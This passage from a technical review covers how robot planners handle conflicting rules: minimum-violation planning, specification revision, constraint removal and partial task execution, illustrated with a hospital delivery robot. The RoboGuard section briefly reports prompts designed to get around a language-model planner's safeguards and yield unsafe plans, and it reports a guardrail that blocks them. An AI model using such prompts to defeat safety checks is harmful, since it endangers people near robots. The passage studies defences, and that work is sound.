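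In the simulations, the choice of measure also affected the car's behaviour. In one case, two obstacles stood some distance apart in the car's lane. With a penalty only for time spent facing the wrong way, the car returned to its lane after the first obstacle and moved out again for the second. The team then added a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted line, to prevent frequent lane changes. The car now stayed in the oncoming lane between the obstacles, facing oncoming traffic for longer, because this scored 84.1, against 87.4 for returning.

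Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart, travelling at about 10 kilometres per hour, moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own.

### Making the search faster

The sampling planner still uses an automaton for the rules, and its running time grows with the square of the number of automaton states. With 1,024 states, that factor is over a million. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues remove it by requiring each rule to have the form "always P", where P describes only the present moment and the next one. The software can then score each short stretch of path separately, without tracking what happened earlier.

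Many traffic rules fit this form, including staying in a lane, keeping clear of obstacles and not crossing a line, and so do S1, S2 and K. A rule such as "don't enter the isolation room until someone has disinfected you" doesn't fit, because the planner has to keep track of whether the disinfection has happened. A hospital with such rules would need the slower method or some extra way to track past events.

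Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give a forbidden crossing a fixed penalty of 1, which also removes an oddity in the earlier measure. Suppose a robot crosses a line on the floor that it should stay behind. Under the 2013 definition, cutting out either everything before the crossing or everything after it would make the trip comply, so the score is the duration of the shorter part. A crossing 10 seconds before the end of the trip would score 10 seconds, while the same crossing in the middle of a 20-minute trip would score 10 minutes. Reyes Castro and colleagues had already used a penalty per crossing in their lane-change experiments, although their general definition measures time.

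In a simulated test of the faster method, a car had to pass a parked vehicle on a road with a solid centre line. Avoiding collisions had the highest priority, staying on the road came second, and keeping clear of the parked vehicle and keeping to the lane shared the third level. After sampling 800 positions, the planner had found paths with no violation on the first two levels. The score on the third was 12.7 when the planner kept only the best connection to each position and 11.9 when it kept all of them. The method is guaranteed to eventually find the best path, except under rules about transitions, such as lane changes. For those rules, it guarantees only the best path among the positions it has sampled.

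### The smallest total relaxation

Wu and Lyu object to fixed priorities because the right trade-off may depend on the situation. Their method, published in March 2026, uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short time ahead, carries out the start of the plan and plans again. In their tests, it planned 2 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. They cite robotaxis that blocked ambulances as examples of what can happen when such a controller finds no solution.

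Their first stage finds the smallest total relaxation that makes a plan possible. The solver minimises the sum of the allowances δ for the soft requirements:

minimise Σ δᵢ, subject to score(hard) ≥ 0, score(softᵢ) ≥ −δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0

A minimum of zero means the constraints do not conflict. A positive minimum is the least violation that any plan must incur. In the delivery, the minimum is 4 minutes if only T is soft. If S1 and S2 are also soft, and the software scores all three in minutes without weights, the minimum is 1 minute and the robot crosses the wet floor, as in the simple total above.

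Several plans can share the same minimum, and a plan with the smallest relaxation may not do the least harm. The second stage therefore allows some extra relaxation, α, and compares the consequences of different plans. It discards a plan if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, which leaves the Pareto-optimal plans. The software finds these by minimising one objective while keeping the others below fixed limits, then repeating with different limits.

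Suppose the objectives in the delivery are minutes on the wet floor, minutes in the quiet ward and minutes late. If α is 0, only Route A is within the budget. If α is 2, the budget rises to 3 and Route C also qualifies. If α is 3, Route B qualifies as well. Each of the three routes is best on two objectives and worst on the third, so comparing them eliminates none. A larger budget would also admit waiting for the floor to dry, but the comparison eliminates that plan because it is 24 minutes late, while Route B is 4 minutes late. Someone still has to choose among the three routes.

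Wu and Lyu choose the Pareto-optimal plan that differs least from what an ordinary controller would have done. This gives the car a definite action, but the choice isn't based on whose safety matters most. If the ordinary controller heads straight for the goal, the rule favours plans that do much the same.

For driving, the objectives are the risks to each nearby road user. The software multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity and by how vulnerable the other party is. Severity depends on the relative speed and on the two masses. With the constants in the paper, and the same scaling for everyone, hitting a 5,000-kilogram ambulance scores nearly six times as high as hitting a pedestrian at the same relative speed and probability, because the pedestrian's greater vulnerability doesn't make up for the difference in mass. A planner that added these risks together would give the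 wrong person priority. Keeping them separate avoids that problem, which is a good argument for the Pareto comparison.

### Two simulated driving cases

In Wu and Lyu's first simulation, a car approaches an intersection with an ambulance close behind it. Parked vehicles on both sides leave no room to pull over, and a pedestrian suddenly starts to cross. The car has three soft requirements: reach the far side, stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, and stay at least 2 metres from the ambulance. Its only hard requirement is to stay within the drivable area.

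The paper shows three plans that the second stage rejects. In one, the car swerves left and speeds up. In another, it steers right without braking. In the third, it brakes sharply and stops in the pedestrian's path, where the ambulance may hit it from behind. In the chosen plan, the car turns left gradually and brakes smoothly.

The solver can therefore relax the car's required distance from the pedestrian but not the edge of the drivable area. Relaxing the distance by 2 metres would reduce it to zero, and the tests set α to 4, so the constraints don't rule out hitting the pedestrian. Only the risk score in the second stage protects against that. A designer could add a hard requirement never to touch a person and still let the solver relax the rest of the 2-metre gap. If no plan could meet that requirement, the solver would again find none, and the car would need another way to choose.

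In the second case, the car is waiting at a red light behind two others when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. A cyclist is coming the other way, and traffic rules forbid the car from entering the emergency lane. With the first stage alone, the car moves slightly into that lane, because this requires the smallest relaxation. With the second stage added, the car accelerates and moves further into the lane to get out of the way. It breaks the lane rule by more than the minimum, but keeps the relaxations of the distance requirements at or near zero for as long as it can.

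The second case is a good argument against simply minimising the total violation. An unweighted sum counts an extra metre in an empty emergency lane the same as an extra metre of exposure to a speeding car, though the exposure is much more serious. A strict order with the distance requirements first could also have sent the controlled car further into the lane, so the case doesn't show that fixed priorities fail. Two hand-built simulations can't show how often the method chooses well, and Wu and Lyu report no collision rates over repeated trials. They name speeding up the Pareto search as future work.

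### RoboGuard

All these methods need requirements in a formal language. Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard for language-model planners, and it generates its safety rules from English and the robot's current map. They describe the step that checks plans against these rules as an extension of the 2013 method of Tůmová and colleagues, simplified to two specifications. One is the safety specification, which joins all the generated rules with "and". The other is the plan proposed by the language model.

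The algorithm returns the proposed plan if it passes the automaton's test and the safety specification otherwise. It never searches for a compromise between the two. On the project page, Ravichandran and colleagues nevertheless describe RoboGuard as producing a plan that "maximally follows user preferences while ensuring safety".

With only two specifications, the 2013 method would also give an all-or-nothing result. If safety has the larger reward and the plan breaks a safety rule, the best choice is to satisfy safety and drop the plan. But the plan is much narrower than the request. Suppose the nurse asks for medicine and the language model proposes Route A. RoboGuard rejects Route A because of the wet floor and returns S1, S2 and K, which a robot standing in the pharmacy already satisfies. The robot delivers the medicine only if the language model then proposes Route B. If the software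 had passed on the request "eventually reach the ward" instead of the chosen route, a minimum-violation planner with a map could have found Route B.

RoboGuard checks one plan with a single language model call of about 4,300 tokens, so it can run repeatedly while the robot works. Searching for alternative plans would take more computation and require a reliable map of the robot's possible moves.

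The paper also describes no check that the generated rules are consistent. If two rules contradict each other, the algorithm rejects every plan and returns a specification that the robot can't satisfy. Rules can also be consistent but impossible to follow on a particular map. For example, a robot with wet floor on both sides can't clear the corridor for an emergency bed without crossing the wet floor. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result is always safe according to the generated rules, but this guarantee is of little use if no behaviour can satisfy them. Before using the rules, the software could search for a plan that satisfies all of them and alert a person if none exists.

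Errors in the rules are a more immediate problem. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, the language model missed some rules and wrote others incorrectly. Even with reasoning, it sometimes missed rules that involved timing or subtle meanings, such as a hammer being a possible weapon.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, for both planning and writing rules. The designer supplied three rules in English: respect privacy, don't harm people and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation, and from 100% to 0% on a real robot, when prompts were designed to get around the planner's own safeguards. The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard.

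The ten safe tasks for indoor settings included inspecting a plant, counting chairs, finding a place to sit and checking whether a door was closed. They show that the safety rules didn't block ordinary work, which matters because a guardrail could stop every harmful plan by rejecting all plans. But a robot can normally do these tasks without breaking any of the three rules, and the harmful tasks, such as driving into someone, have no acceptable version for a planner to find. Neither group resembles the delivery, where the request is legitimate, the first plan breaks a rule, and a slightly worse plan would be fine. The results therefore don't show how much of a legitimate task RoboGuard preserves when a conflict arises.

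Ravichandran and colleagues also varied the rules by setting. For disaster response, they left out the privacy rule because the robot's main job was to find and help victims. For construction sites, they left out the rule about hazardous areas because the robot was designed to cross them. The robot completed all the safe tasks in the disaster setting, but the researchers had already removed the most likely conflict by leaving out the privacy rule.

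## Changing the request so that it can be carried out

A minimum-violation planner keeps the original request but violates part of it. Specification revision changes the request and then looks for a plan that fully satisfies the new version. For the delivery, both methods can lead to Route B. The minimum-violation planner records that Route B misses T by 4 minutes, while revision replaces "within 10 minutes" with "within 14 minutes" so that Route B satisfies the whole request.

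A revision helps because the nurse can read it before the robot moves. She can judge "Is 14 minutes all right?" more easily than a violation score, and if the answer is no, she can send a colleague instead. If she agrees, the robot has a definite deadline that a monitor can check.

A revision can lose information, though. Suppose the corridor dries early, while the robot is still near the start of Route B. Arriving at minute 14 still satisfies the new request, so the request doesn't require the planner to turn the robot back and take the faster Route A. Keeping the original deadline as a soft requirement avoids this.

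To set up a revision problem, a designer lists the allowed edits and assigns each one a penalty. The software then searches for the combination of edits that makes a plan possible with the lowest total penalty. If the only allowed edit is to postpone T's deadline, with a penalty of 1 per minute, the solution is to postpone it by 4 minutes, for a total penalty of 4. A deadline of 13 minutes would still be too short for Route B, the fastest route that breaks no safety rule.

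### Removing conditions from an automaton

Kim and colleagues define the edits on the automaton that represents the specification. The automaton can move from one state to another only when the conditions on that transition hold. An edit deletes one condition from one transition, and the method measures a revision by the number of deletions. It never adds states, transitions or conditions, so that the result stays close to what the user meant. Any plan that met the original specification also meets the revised one.

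Suppose the automaton for the delivery has a clock, and its final transition requires the robot to be at the ward within 10 minutes. Until it arrives, the robot must keep off wet floors, stay out of the quiet ward and keep its box locked. Deleting any one of these four requirements makes a plan possible.

| Condition deleted | Cost | What the robot can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 minutes | 1 | Take Route B |
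| At the ward | 1 | Stay in the pharmacy |
| Not on a wet floor | 1 | Take Route A |
| Not in the quiet ward | 1 | Take Route C |

The first deletion leaves a sensible request, "bring the medicine". This improves on the method of Tůmová and colleagues, which discards a whole requirement if the robot can't meet it. But the second deletion counts as a change of the same size and leaves a request that the robot satisfies by doing nothing. The last two remove safety rules. The basic definition doesn't protect any condition, so a designer would have to exclude the safety rules from the possible edits.

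### Why the cheapest edit is hard to find

One deletion can open many steps in the planner's search graph, but its penalty is counted only once. Finding the revision with the lowest total penalty is therefore not an ordinary shortest-path problem, as it would be if each deletion opened only one step.

For example, suppose a nurse asks the robot to avoid both the lobby and the cafeteria. The robot can reach a junction through either one, but the only way onward crosses another part of the cafeteria. Either route to the junction requires deleting one condition. The lobby route then requires deleting the cafeteria condition too, for a total of two deletions, while the cafeteria route requires no more. Because the routes are tied at the junction, a planner that keeps only one route with the fewest deletions to each place may discard the cafeteria route.

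Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns a logic puzzle known to be hard into a revision problem. For each variable in the puzzle, the path must include one of two deletions, which stand for "true" and "false". Each deletion also opens steps further along the path, one for every clause that choice satisfies. A path with only one deletion per variable exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

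Their approximation adapts Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. At each node, it keeps the smallest set of deletions found so far. It always finds a valid revision if one exists, but it can delete many more conditions than necessary. In one constructed example, the best revision deletes three conditions regardless of the graph's size, while the approximation deletes one more for each junction added to the graph.

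The approximation did much better on random graphs. Kim and colleagues compared it with a brute-force search on 200 problems at each of six sizes. At the largest size, 529 nodes, the approximation took 1.9 seconds on average. The brute-force search averaged 36 minutes and finished only 137 of the 200 problems within its eight-hour limit. On the problems that both methods finished, the approximation deleted at most a third more conditions than necessary.

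Brute force probably finished only the easier problems. At 529 nodes, its largest revision had 5 deletions. On the problems it left unsolved at that size, the approximation returned as many as 30 deletions, though it is unknown how many of those were necessary.

The output can also be hard to read. In a simulated data-gathering mission, the approximation's proposed change was to remove a location called g3, which appeared several times in the formula. Kim and colleagues had to modify their translation software to find out which occurrences to remove. A nurse can't approve a deletion from a transition between two numbered states, so someone has to turn it back into a sentence. Kim and colleagues leave that step to future work.

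### Obstacles in the way

Sometimes the request is fine but objects block the robot's path. Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, looks for the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would open a route. One application is explaining a failure to a person, for instance by naming two carts in the way.

This problem is hard for the same reason as automaton revision. A path may meet the same obstacle several times, but someone has to move it only once. *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* shows that the problem is hard even for a robot moving in a plane. Its indoor example of removable obstacles is doors that can be opened. *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) gives an easier case. If the plane contains n obstacles, each in one piece without holes,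 and the smallest removal set has fewer than (n + 1)/3 members, software can find that set in polynomial time. With 20 obstacles, this covers any problem that needs at most six removals.

*Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2026) presents a newer approximation. The method searches from the start and the goal at once, collects obstacles that both searches run into, and then looks for a smaller set among them. On six benchmarks, it was 3.4 to 33.7 times faster than exact search. It found the smallest set on three and chose at most 31.25% more obstacles than necessary on the others.

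In one of these tests, a robot arm had to reach an object in a cluttered space. A greedy search chose seven objects to move, while the new method chose two, which reduced the total planning time from 84.72 to 30.59 seconds. But the new method treats all objects as equally difficult to remove, and it doesn't plan how to move them.

Counting removals also hides the difference between changing the building and changing a rule. In the delivery example, suppose the software treats the wet floor and the quiet ward as obstacles. Removing either one lets the robot meet its deadline, so the two options tie. But removing the quiet ward means somebody has to let the robot drive past sleeping patients, while a cleaner can dry the wet floor. If drying takes 5 minutes and the robot waits in the pharmacy until it's done, the robot can take Route A and deliver the medicine at minute 9 without any change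 to the requirements.

Counting the obstacles to remove can also overstate the work, since a cart that sticks out by 10 centimetres only needs a push. *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning* (Hauser, 2013) therefore minimises how far obstacles have to move instead of how many have to be removed.

### Trading the request against the chance of success

A request can be possible but likely to fail. *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* (Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2016) extends revision to robots whose actions have uncertain results. In its example, a home robot must carry a tray of dishes to the kitchen without going through the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct way in, so the robot has a 60% chance of arriving that way without breaking anything, whereas it always succeeds if it goes through the bedroom.

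The user sets a penalty for substituting one place for another. Here, the penalty is 1 for going through the bedroom instead of the common room and 10 for ending up in the common room instead of the kitchen. The software then computes the best trade-offs between the chance of success and the penalty. The robot succeeds 60% of the time with no revision and always succeeds with a revision that has a penalty of 1. In the options between these two, the robot chooses its route at random. If it chose each route half the time, it would succeed in 80% of trips with an average penalty of 0.5. Few people would want to approve a random choice, so the software should probably show only the unrevised plan and the revision that always succeeds.

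In a larger simulation, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to visit three regions in order without hitting an obstacle, and the user set a penalty for skipping each region.

| Average revision cost | Probability of success | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | Tried to visit all three regions |
| 1.9 | 88% | Skipped the region that was hardest to reach |
| 4.0 | 99% | Stopped early where a collision was likely |
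| 5.7 | 100% | Stayed where it started |

The last policy always succeeds because the revision removed everything the robot was supposed to do. The percentage measures success at the revised task, so it is of little use to the user unless the software also shows what is left of the original task.

The method is useful for deadlines because the smallest possible extension leaves no time to spare. Suppose people in the corridors sometimes slow the robot down, so that Route B takes 14 minutes in 70% of deliveries, 16 minutes in 20% and 20 minutes in 10%. The robot would then meet a 14-minute deadline in 70% of deliveries, a 16-minute deadline in 90% and a 20-minute deadline in all of them. The nurse may prefer the 20-minute deadline because the robot would always meet it.

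To consider every revision, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska build a model that grows exponentially with the number of allowed substitutions in the worst case. In their two small grid tasks, each model took less than 22 seconds to build.

### Loosening a deadline or a distance

Deleting a condition that contains a number is needlessly drastic, because software can loosen the condition gradually instead. For example, software can loosen the STL requirement "reach the ward within 10 minutes" by postponing the deadline or enlarging the area that counts as the ward.

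To do this, the solver gives each limit a slack variable, similar to the allowances in Wu and Lyu's driving method, and penalizes its use. For a revision, the software also writes the final slack amounts into the formula and plans again without slack. In the delivery example, a slack of 4 minutes changes F[0,10] ward to F[0,14] ward, which Route B satisfies.

The penalties determine which part changes. Suppose the edge of the wet floor is 120 metres from the ward, and the robot can't get any closer within 10 minutes without breaking a safety rule. The solver can add 4 minutes to the deadline or accept any position within 120 metres of the ward. If the penalty is 1 per minute and 0.05 per metre, the extra time adds 4 and the extra distance adds 6, so the robot takes Route B. If the penalty per metre is 0.02, the extra distance adds only 2.4, so the robot drives to the edge of the wet floor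 and stops there with the medicine, which counts as a delivery under the revised formula.

### A drone system that repairs its own instructions

Ping and colleagues cite several earlier repair methods that depend on costs or priorities fixed in advance. They argue that the smallest formal change can weaken the condition that matters most to the user, even when the user would happily have accepted a delay instead. Their drone system, published in March 2026, uses a language model to choose what to change.

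The system first translates an English instruction into STL. Ping and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 20,000 instructions paired with formulas. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had generated the reasoning that connects each instruction to its formula. In a further round of training, the small model generated several answers to each instruction and received higher rewards for correct syntax and for formulas that resembled the right one.

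On 4,000 new instructions from the same dataset, the trained model produced exactly the right formula 98.0% of the time. The same model scored 93.3% when trained without the written reasoning and 45.2% with no special training. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 94.8%. The paper's text gives the gain from reasoning as 5.8 percentage points, but the scores in its table differ by 4.7.

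Next, a mixed-integer solver looks for a trajectory. If none exists, it extracts an irreducible infeasible group, a conflict set made up of the solver's own equations and limits. These are hard to interpret because a single phrase such as "always avoid the obstacle" becomes a separate set of constraints at every time step. The software therefore records which part of the formula, and which moment, each constraint came from. It uses this record to describe the conflict as a short list of conditions, each with its time interval, temporal operator (such as "eventually") and role in the task.

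The language model receives this list together with the original instruction and the formula. For each condition, it chooses to loosen either the time or the condition itself, but not both, and it doesn't set any amounts. The software never offers it safety constraints, such as obstacles and no-fly zones, to loosen. The solver then adds slack where the model has allowed it, and the software rewrites the formula with the resulting numbers and plans again.

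For the delivery, the solver would trace the conflict to S1, S2 and T. The software would withhold S1 and S2, and the language model would select how to loosen T. If the model allowed more time, the solver would find that 4 minutes were enough.

Ping and colleagues tested the repair on one simulated task. A drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle blocked the direct path and the detour took too long. The system extended the deadline to 30 seconds, and the drone flew around the obstacle to the goal.

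This test shows that the steps work together, but not whether the language model chooses well. The system also treated the size and position of the goal as safety-critical, so the deadline was the only thing it could loosen. Ping and colleagues report no success rate for repairs over a set of tasks. They also flew a real drone, which searched three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones, but they report no repair during that flight.

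The repairs may also not be as small as possible. The solver minimises a single total that combines the slack penalties with control effort and a reward for keeping a safe margin. If the penalty for delay is low, the solver may extend the deadline further than necessary because a slower flight takes less effort. Minimising the slack before improving the flight would prevent this.

The model receives both the instruction and the formula, so it might detect a translation mistake, but it can't report one because its only possible outputs are "time" and "condition". Protecting the safety constraints also depends on labelling them correctly. In the test, the operator's sentence contained both the deadline and the order to avoid the obstacle. Software can easily recognise avoiding an obstacle or a no-fly zone as a safety constraint, but an operator might also say "keep away from the picnickers",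 and Ping and colleagues don't explain how the system would classify that.

The repaired formula then goes straight to the planner without the operator's approval. An approval step would be easy to add, because anyone can understand a change like "30 seconds instead of 20".

### When the smallest change is the wrong one

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to deliver one medicine and collect trays from five rooms before noon, and there is time for only one of these jobs. A method that deletes as few conditions as possible would cancel the medicine, because that deletes one condition and cancelling the trays deletes five. If the nurse had written "collect the trays from the east wing" as a single condition, the two options would have tied, even though the work is the same.

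Something similar happens in an example from Kim and colleagues. A robot must put object 2 in a certain place after object 1, perhaps to stack one on the other. Another requirement keeps object 1 out of that place until object 2 is there, and the robot can move only one object at a time. Their algorithm deletes the condition that object 1 must be put there. This is the smallest edit, but it leaves object 1 where it was, so there is no stack. In another of their examples, three revisions tie for smallest and the algorithm returns only one, so the user never learns about the other two.

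Giving each condition a level of importance helps. Kim and colleagues mention a later version of their method that can minimise either the sum of the deleted conditions' levels or the highest level among them. Suppose the medicine has level 4 and each of the five trays has level 1. Minimising the sum would still cancel the medicine, because the trays add up to 5. Minimising the highest level would cancel the trays instead, because none of them is above level 1. But this second measure ignores how many conditions are deleted, so it would also cancel 50 jobs at level 1 to save one job at level 2.

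These measures can rank edits only by numbers that somebody has supplied, and they can't detect when a request has lost its purpose. As a partial check, the software should reject any revision that the robot could satisfy by standing still if the original request required it to move. This would rule out a revision that lets the robot stay in the pharmacy, but not one that lets it stop at the edge of the wet floor.

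### Fixed costs, a language model or the user

Costs fixed in advance are as predictable as fixed priorities, but they take work to set. The grid simulation by Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska used seven place labels, which gives 42 possible substitutions, of which the user allowed only three for the three-region task. Such costs also ignore context, as fixed priorities do. A ten-minute deadline may be a rough guess for routine supplies but a strict limit for a drug that a patient needs before surgery.

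A language model can take this into account if the nurse mentions it. The weakness of Ping and colleagues' arrangement is that the model chooses what to loosen before the solver has calculated by how much. If Route B were closed, loosening the time would mean waiting for the floor to dry and arriving at minute 34. The model might choose that repair for a 4-minute delay but not for a 24-minute one. The software could instead work out each repair first and show the model the results, though this would require running the solver more often.

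The nurse is the best judge of what she needs, but she can answer only if she is available. As with the question about the quiet ward, waiting for her answer also delays the medicine. In this case, Route B breaks no safety rule, so the robot could set off along it while it waits and turn back if she says no.

People can approve revisions ahead of time for jobs that recur. In the factory study by Wilde and colleagues, the robot could already use the best route a person had approved while the software continued to present alternatives. People whose original rules had slowed the robot most gained the most from the revisions. Twenty comparisons are reasonable for a route that a robot drives every day, but too many for a single delivery at night.

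A hospital could combine these methods. It could approve small changes in advance, such as delays of up to 5 minutes for routine supplies. The robot would then take Route B and tell the nurse when it will arrive. For larger changes, the solver could compute a few workable revisions, a language model could remove those that defeat the purpose of the request and put the rest into plain English, and the nurse could choose one. These options should include only changes to her own request, because S1 and S2 protect other people and she may not have the authority to relax them.

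## Carrying out part of a task

When a request has several parts, the robot can do only some of them. This is called partial execution. The robot follows every safety rule, drops some task requirements and meets the others in full.

Suppose the nurse orders medicine for the ward and dressings for a staffed desk just outside the quiet ward, both to be delivered within 10 minutes. The desk is on Route C, 3 minutes from the pharmacy. All the plans below keep S1, S2 and K.

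| Plan | Dressings reach the desk | Medicine reaches the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Desk only | 3 min | Never |
| Desk, back to the pharmacy, then Route B | 3 min | 20 min |
| Route B, back to the pharmacy, then the desk | 31 min | 14 min |

The robot can deliver the dressings on time but not the medicine. If it delivers the dressings first, the medicine arrives 6 minutes later than if the robot had gone straight to the ward.

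It may be better for someone else to bring the medicine. If a colleague needs 8 minutes to bring it from the pharmacy and the nurse hears about the problem immediately, both items arrive on time. If she finds out only when the robot gets back at minute 6, the medicine arrives at minute 14. The robot also has to leave the medicine in the pharmacy, because the colleague can't collect it from a locked box on its way to the desk.

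### Choosing which goals to achieve

Oversubscription planning means choosing the most valuable set of goals that fits within a limited budget. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes the problem at NASA, where telescopes receive more requests than they can handle and a Mars rover can visit only a few rocks at a time. At the time, most planners reported failure unless they could achieve every goal.

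A simple way to choose goals is to go down the list in order of importance and keep each one that still fits the robot's resources. Smith notes that this works reasonably well when the resources a goal needs don't depend on what the robot does before it, but for a rover they do. In his example, a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving to rock 1 takes 4 units, collecting a sample there takes 3 and photographing the rock takes 1, so the rover can do both in one trip. If each goal is counted with its own drive, the sample takes 7 units and the photograph takes 5, and the rover seems to have enough energy for only one.

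Smith's method estimates the resources needed for each experiment separately from those needed for travel. It then solves a problem in which a salesman with a fixed amount of gas collects prizes from different cities. The solution suggests which goals to pursue and in what order, and a full planner then produces the detailed plan.

Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, define the quality of a plan as

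quality = value of the final state, if total cost ≤ budget; −∞ otherwise.

Oversubscription planning maximises value within a fixed budget, whereas ordinary planning minimises the cost of reaching a fixed goal. The designer doesn't have to put cost and value (minutes and medicine, for example) on a common scale, which would be necessary if the planner subtracted one from the other. The designer can prevent the planner from breaking safety rules by removing every forbidden move before the search begins.

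With a budget of 10 minutes, the best plan for the nurse's order is to go only to the desk, because the robot can't deliver the medicine in time. The designer can instead extend the budget and give late medicine some value. Suppose the dressings are worth 1 point if they arrive on time and nothing otherwise, while the medicine is worth 5 points minus 0.25 for each minute it is late. Going to the desk first then scores 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and taking Route B first scores 4, so the robot should deliver the medicine first.

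Domshlak and Mirkis use a similar example, in which a truck must drive to a depot, load two packages and take them to another town. Each action costs 1 unit, so delivering one package costs 4 and delivering both costs 6. With a budget of 5, the truck could deliver one package and load the second, but not unload it. The value function gives this plan the same score as one that leaves the second package at the depot, although a package locked in a truck may be harder for someone else to deliver.

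### Measuring progress through a task

When doors may be closed or people may be in the way, a robot can't predict which goals it will achieve. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) gives the example of a robot that checks every office in a building. One closed door makes the full task impossible, but the robot should still check the other offices.

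Their software computes a policy, which gives the robot an action for every situation in the model. It has three objectives in strict order:

1. Maximise the probability of completing the whole task.
2. Without lowering that probability, maximise the expected progress.
3. Without lowering either, minimise the expected time or other cost.

They measure progress on the task automaton. Each state q has a distance d(q) from completion:

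- d(q) = 0 if the task is complete
- d(q) = the smallest value of d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′) over the next states q′, if completion is still possible
- d(q) = the number of states in the automaton, if it is not

Here n(q, q′) is the number of combinations of true and false statements that move the automaton from q to q′. Lacerda and colleagues assume that a move is easier if more combinations allow it, so it adds less distance. The robot earns progress equal to the reduction in distance, but only for moves the automaton can't reverse. Otherwise, the robot could earn progress repeatedly by going around a loop.

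The two-item order uses three statements, "at the desk", "at the ward" and "on a wet floor", which have eight combinations of true and false. Suppose the robot must visit both places and stay off wet floors until it has visited both. After one delivery, four combinations complete the task, so the distance is 1/4. At the start, the distance is 1/2, because two combinations put the robot at both places at once. The measure counts these two combinations, although they are physically impossible, because it doesn't use the map.

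Each delivery therefore counts for 1/4, although the medicine matters more than the dressings. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) instead derives the cost of a violation from costs the user assigns to individual statements.

In the office test, the robot had to visit three rooms, each with a 90% chance that the door was open. The best possible chance of completing the task was therefore 0.9³, or 72.9%. One direct route carried a 20% chance of ending up in front of a fire exit that the robot was supposed to avoid, so the robot took a detour. When it found a door closed, it went on to the nearest unvisited room. On average, successful runs took 13.8 minutes, and failed runs took 6.42 minutes because the robot had fewer rooms to visit. Computing the policy took about 9 minutes, but the robot then didn't need to replan, whichever doors were closed.

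The strict order can lead to a bad gamble. If one policy has a 1% chance of delivering ten items and otherwise delivers none, while another always delivers nine, the software chooses the first.

Putting a safety rule inside the task formula is also risky. The method accepts only tasks that the robot can complete in a finite time, so it can't express "always avoid the fire exit". In the test formula, the rule applies only until the robot has visited all three rooms, and the only penalty for breaking it earlier is that the robot can make no further progress on the task. For a rule like S1, the designer should instead delete every move that might take the robot onto a wet floor.

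### Partial satisfaction for robot teams

A team may have too few robots to complete a mission. *Partial Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems* (Cardona and Vasile, 2022) gives an example in which a mission needs three robots with cameras at one place and two at another, but the team has only four. The paper's method completes one task and part of the other.

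The software represents an STL formula as a tree, with the whole mission at the top and simple conditions at the bottom. It gives each part a satisfaction fraction between 0 and 1. An "and" gets the average of its parts, an "always" gets the average over time, and an "or" or "eventually" gets the highest value.

Two of Cardona and Vasile's three methods prioritise satisfying large parts of the tree in full. The third, which has fewer variables, maximises only the overall fraction. In one test, a robot had to be in regions B and D at the same time. The first two methods sent it to D. The third sent it to a position with the right north–south coordinate for B and the right east–west coordinate for D. That position scored the same as being in D, but it was in region A, where the robot had started, so the robot completed neither task. Cardona and Vasile made the two tasks symmetric to expose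 this weakness.

Averaging also makes it easy to sacrifice a safety rule to meet another requirement. Suppose the four requirements of the original delivery are weighted equally and scored over the first 10 minutes. Route A breaks S1 for 1 minute, so S1 scores 0.9 and the average is 0.975. Route B misses T completely, so its average is 0.75. The third method would therefore choose Route A, which crosses the wet floor, unless the designer imposed S1 as a separate hard constraint.

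Brackets can also change the priorities. The formulas (S1 ∧ S2) ∧ T and S1 ∧ (S2 ∧ T) are logically equivalent, but the first gives priority to T and the second to S1, because a requirement closer to the top of the tree counts for more. A language model translating the request could change the priorities just by placing the brackets differently.

### When part of a task is worse than nothing

More progress doesn't always leave people better off. Some tasks pass through states that are more dangerous than the starting point.

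| Task | Where the robot stops | Why this is worse than not starting |
|---|---|---|
| Heat some soup | The stove is on and the robot has left | Nobody is there to prevent a fire |
| Deliver medicine | The medicine is on an unattended counter | Anyone can take it, whereas the pharmacy was locked |
| Lift a patient out of bed | The patient is halfway up | The patient may fall, and the robot can't let go |
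| Fetch supplies from a locked room | The door is open | Anyone can enter |

A planner that counts steps would give the robot credit in every row. Switching on the stove is one of three steps if the other two are heating the soup and switching the stove off.

Before the robot starts part of a task, the software should check whether every point where the robot could stop is safe, whether it can undo its steps, whether the part is useful on its own, and whether the user knows what will be left undone.

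An unforeseen event can interrupt the robot between any two steps, so the check has to cover the intermediate states as well as the planned endpoint. The designer can label the states that are safe to leave unattended, such as "door locked" and "patient lying in bed". The software then works backwards to find every state from which the robot can reliably reach a labelled state, either by finishing or by undoing what it has done. It should reject any plan that enters a state outside this set.

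Undoing a step may require the same equipment that failed. If a robot's lifting motor breaks while it is holding a patient, it can't use that motor to lower them, so it needs another way to do so or a person standing by. A robot can also run out of time to undo a step. If it has 3 minutes of battery left and needs 2 minutes to fetch supplies and 2 to return and lock the door, it shouldn't unlock the door.

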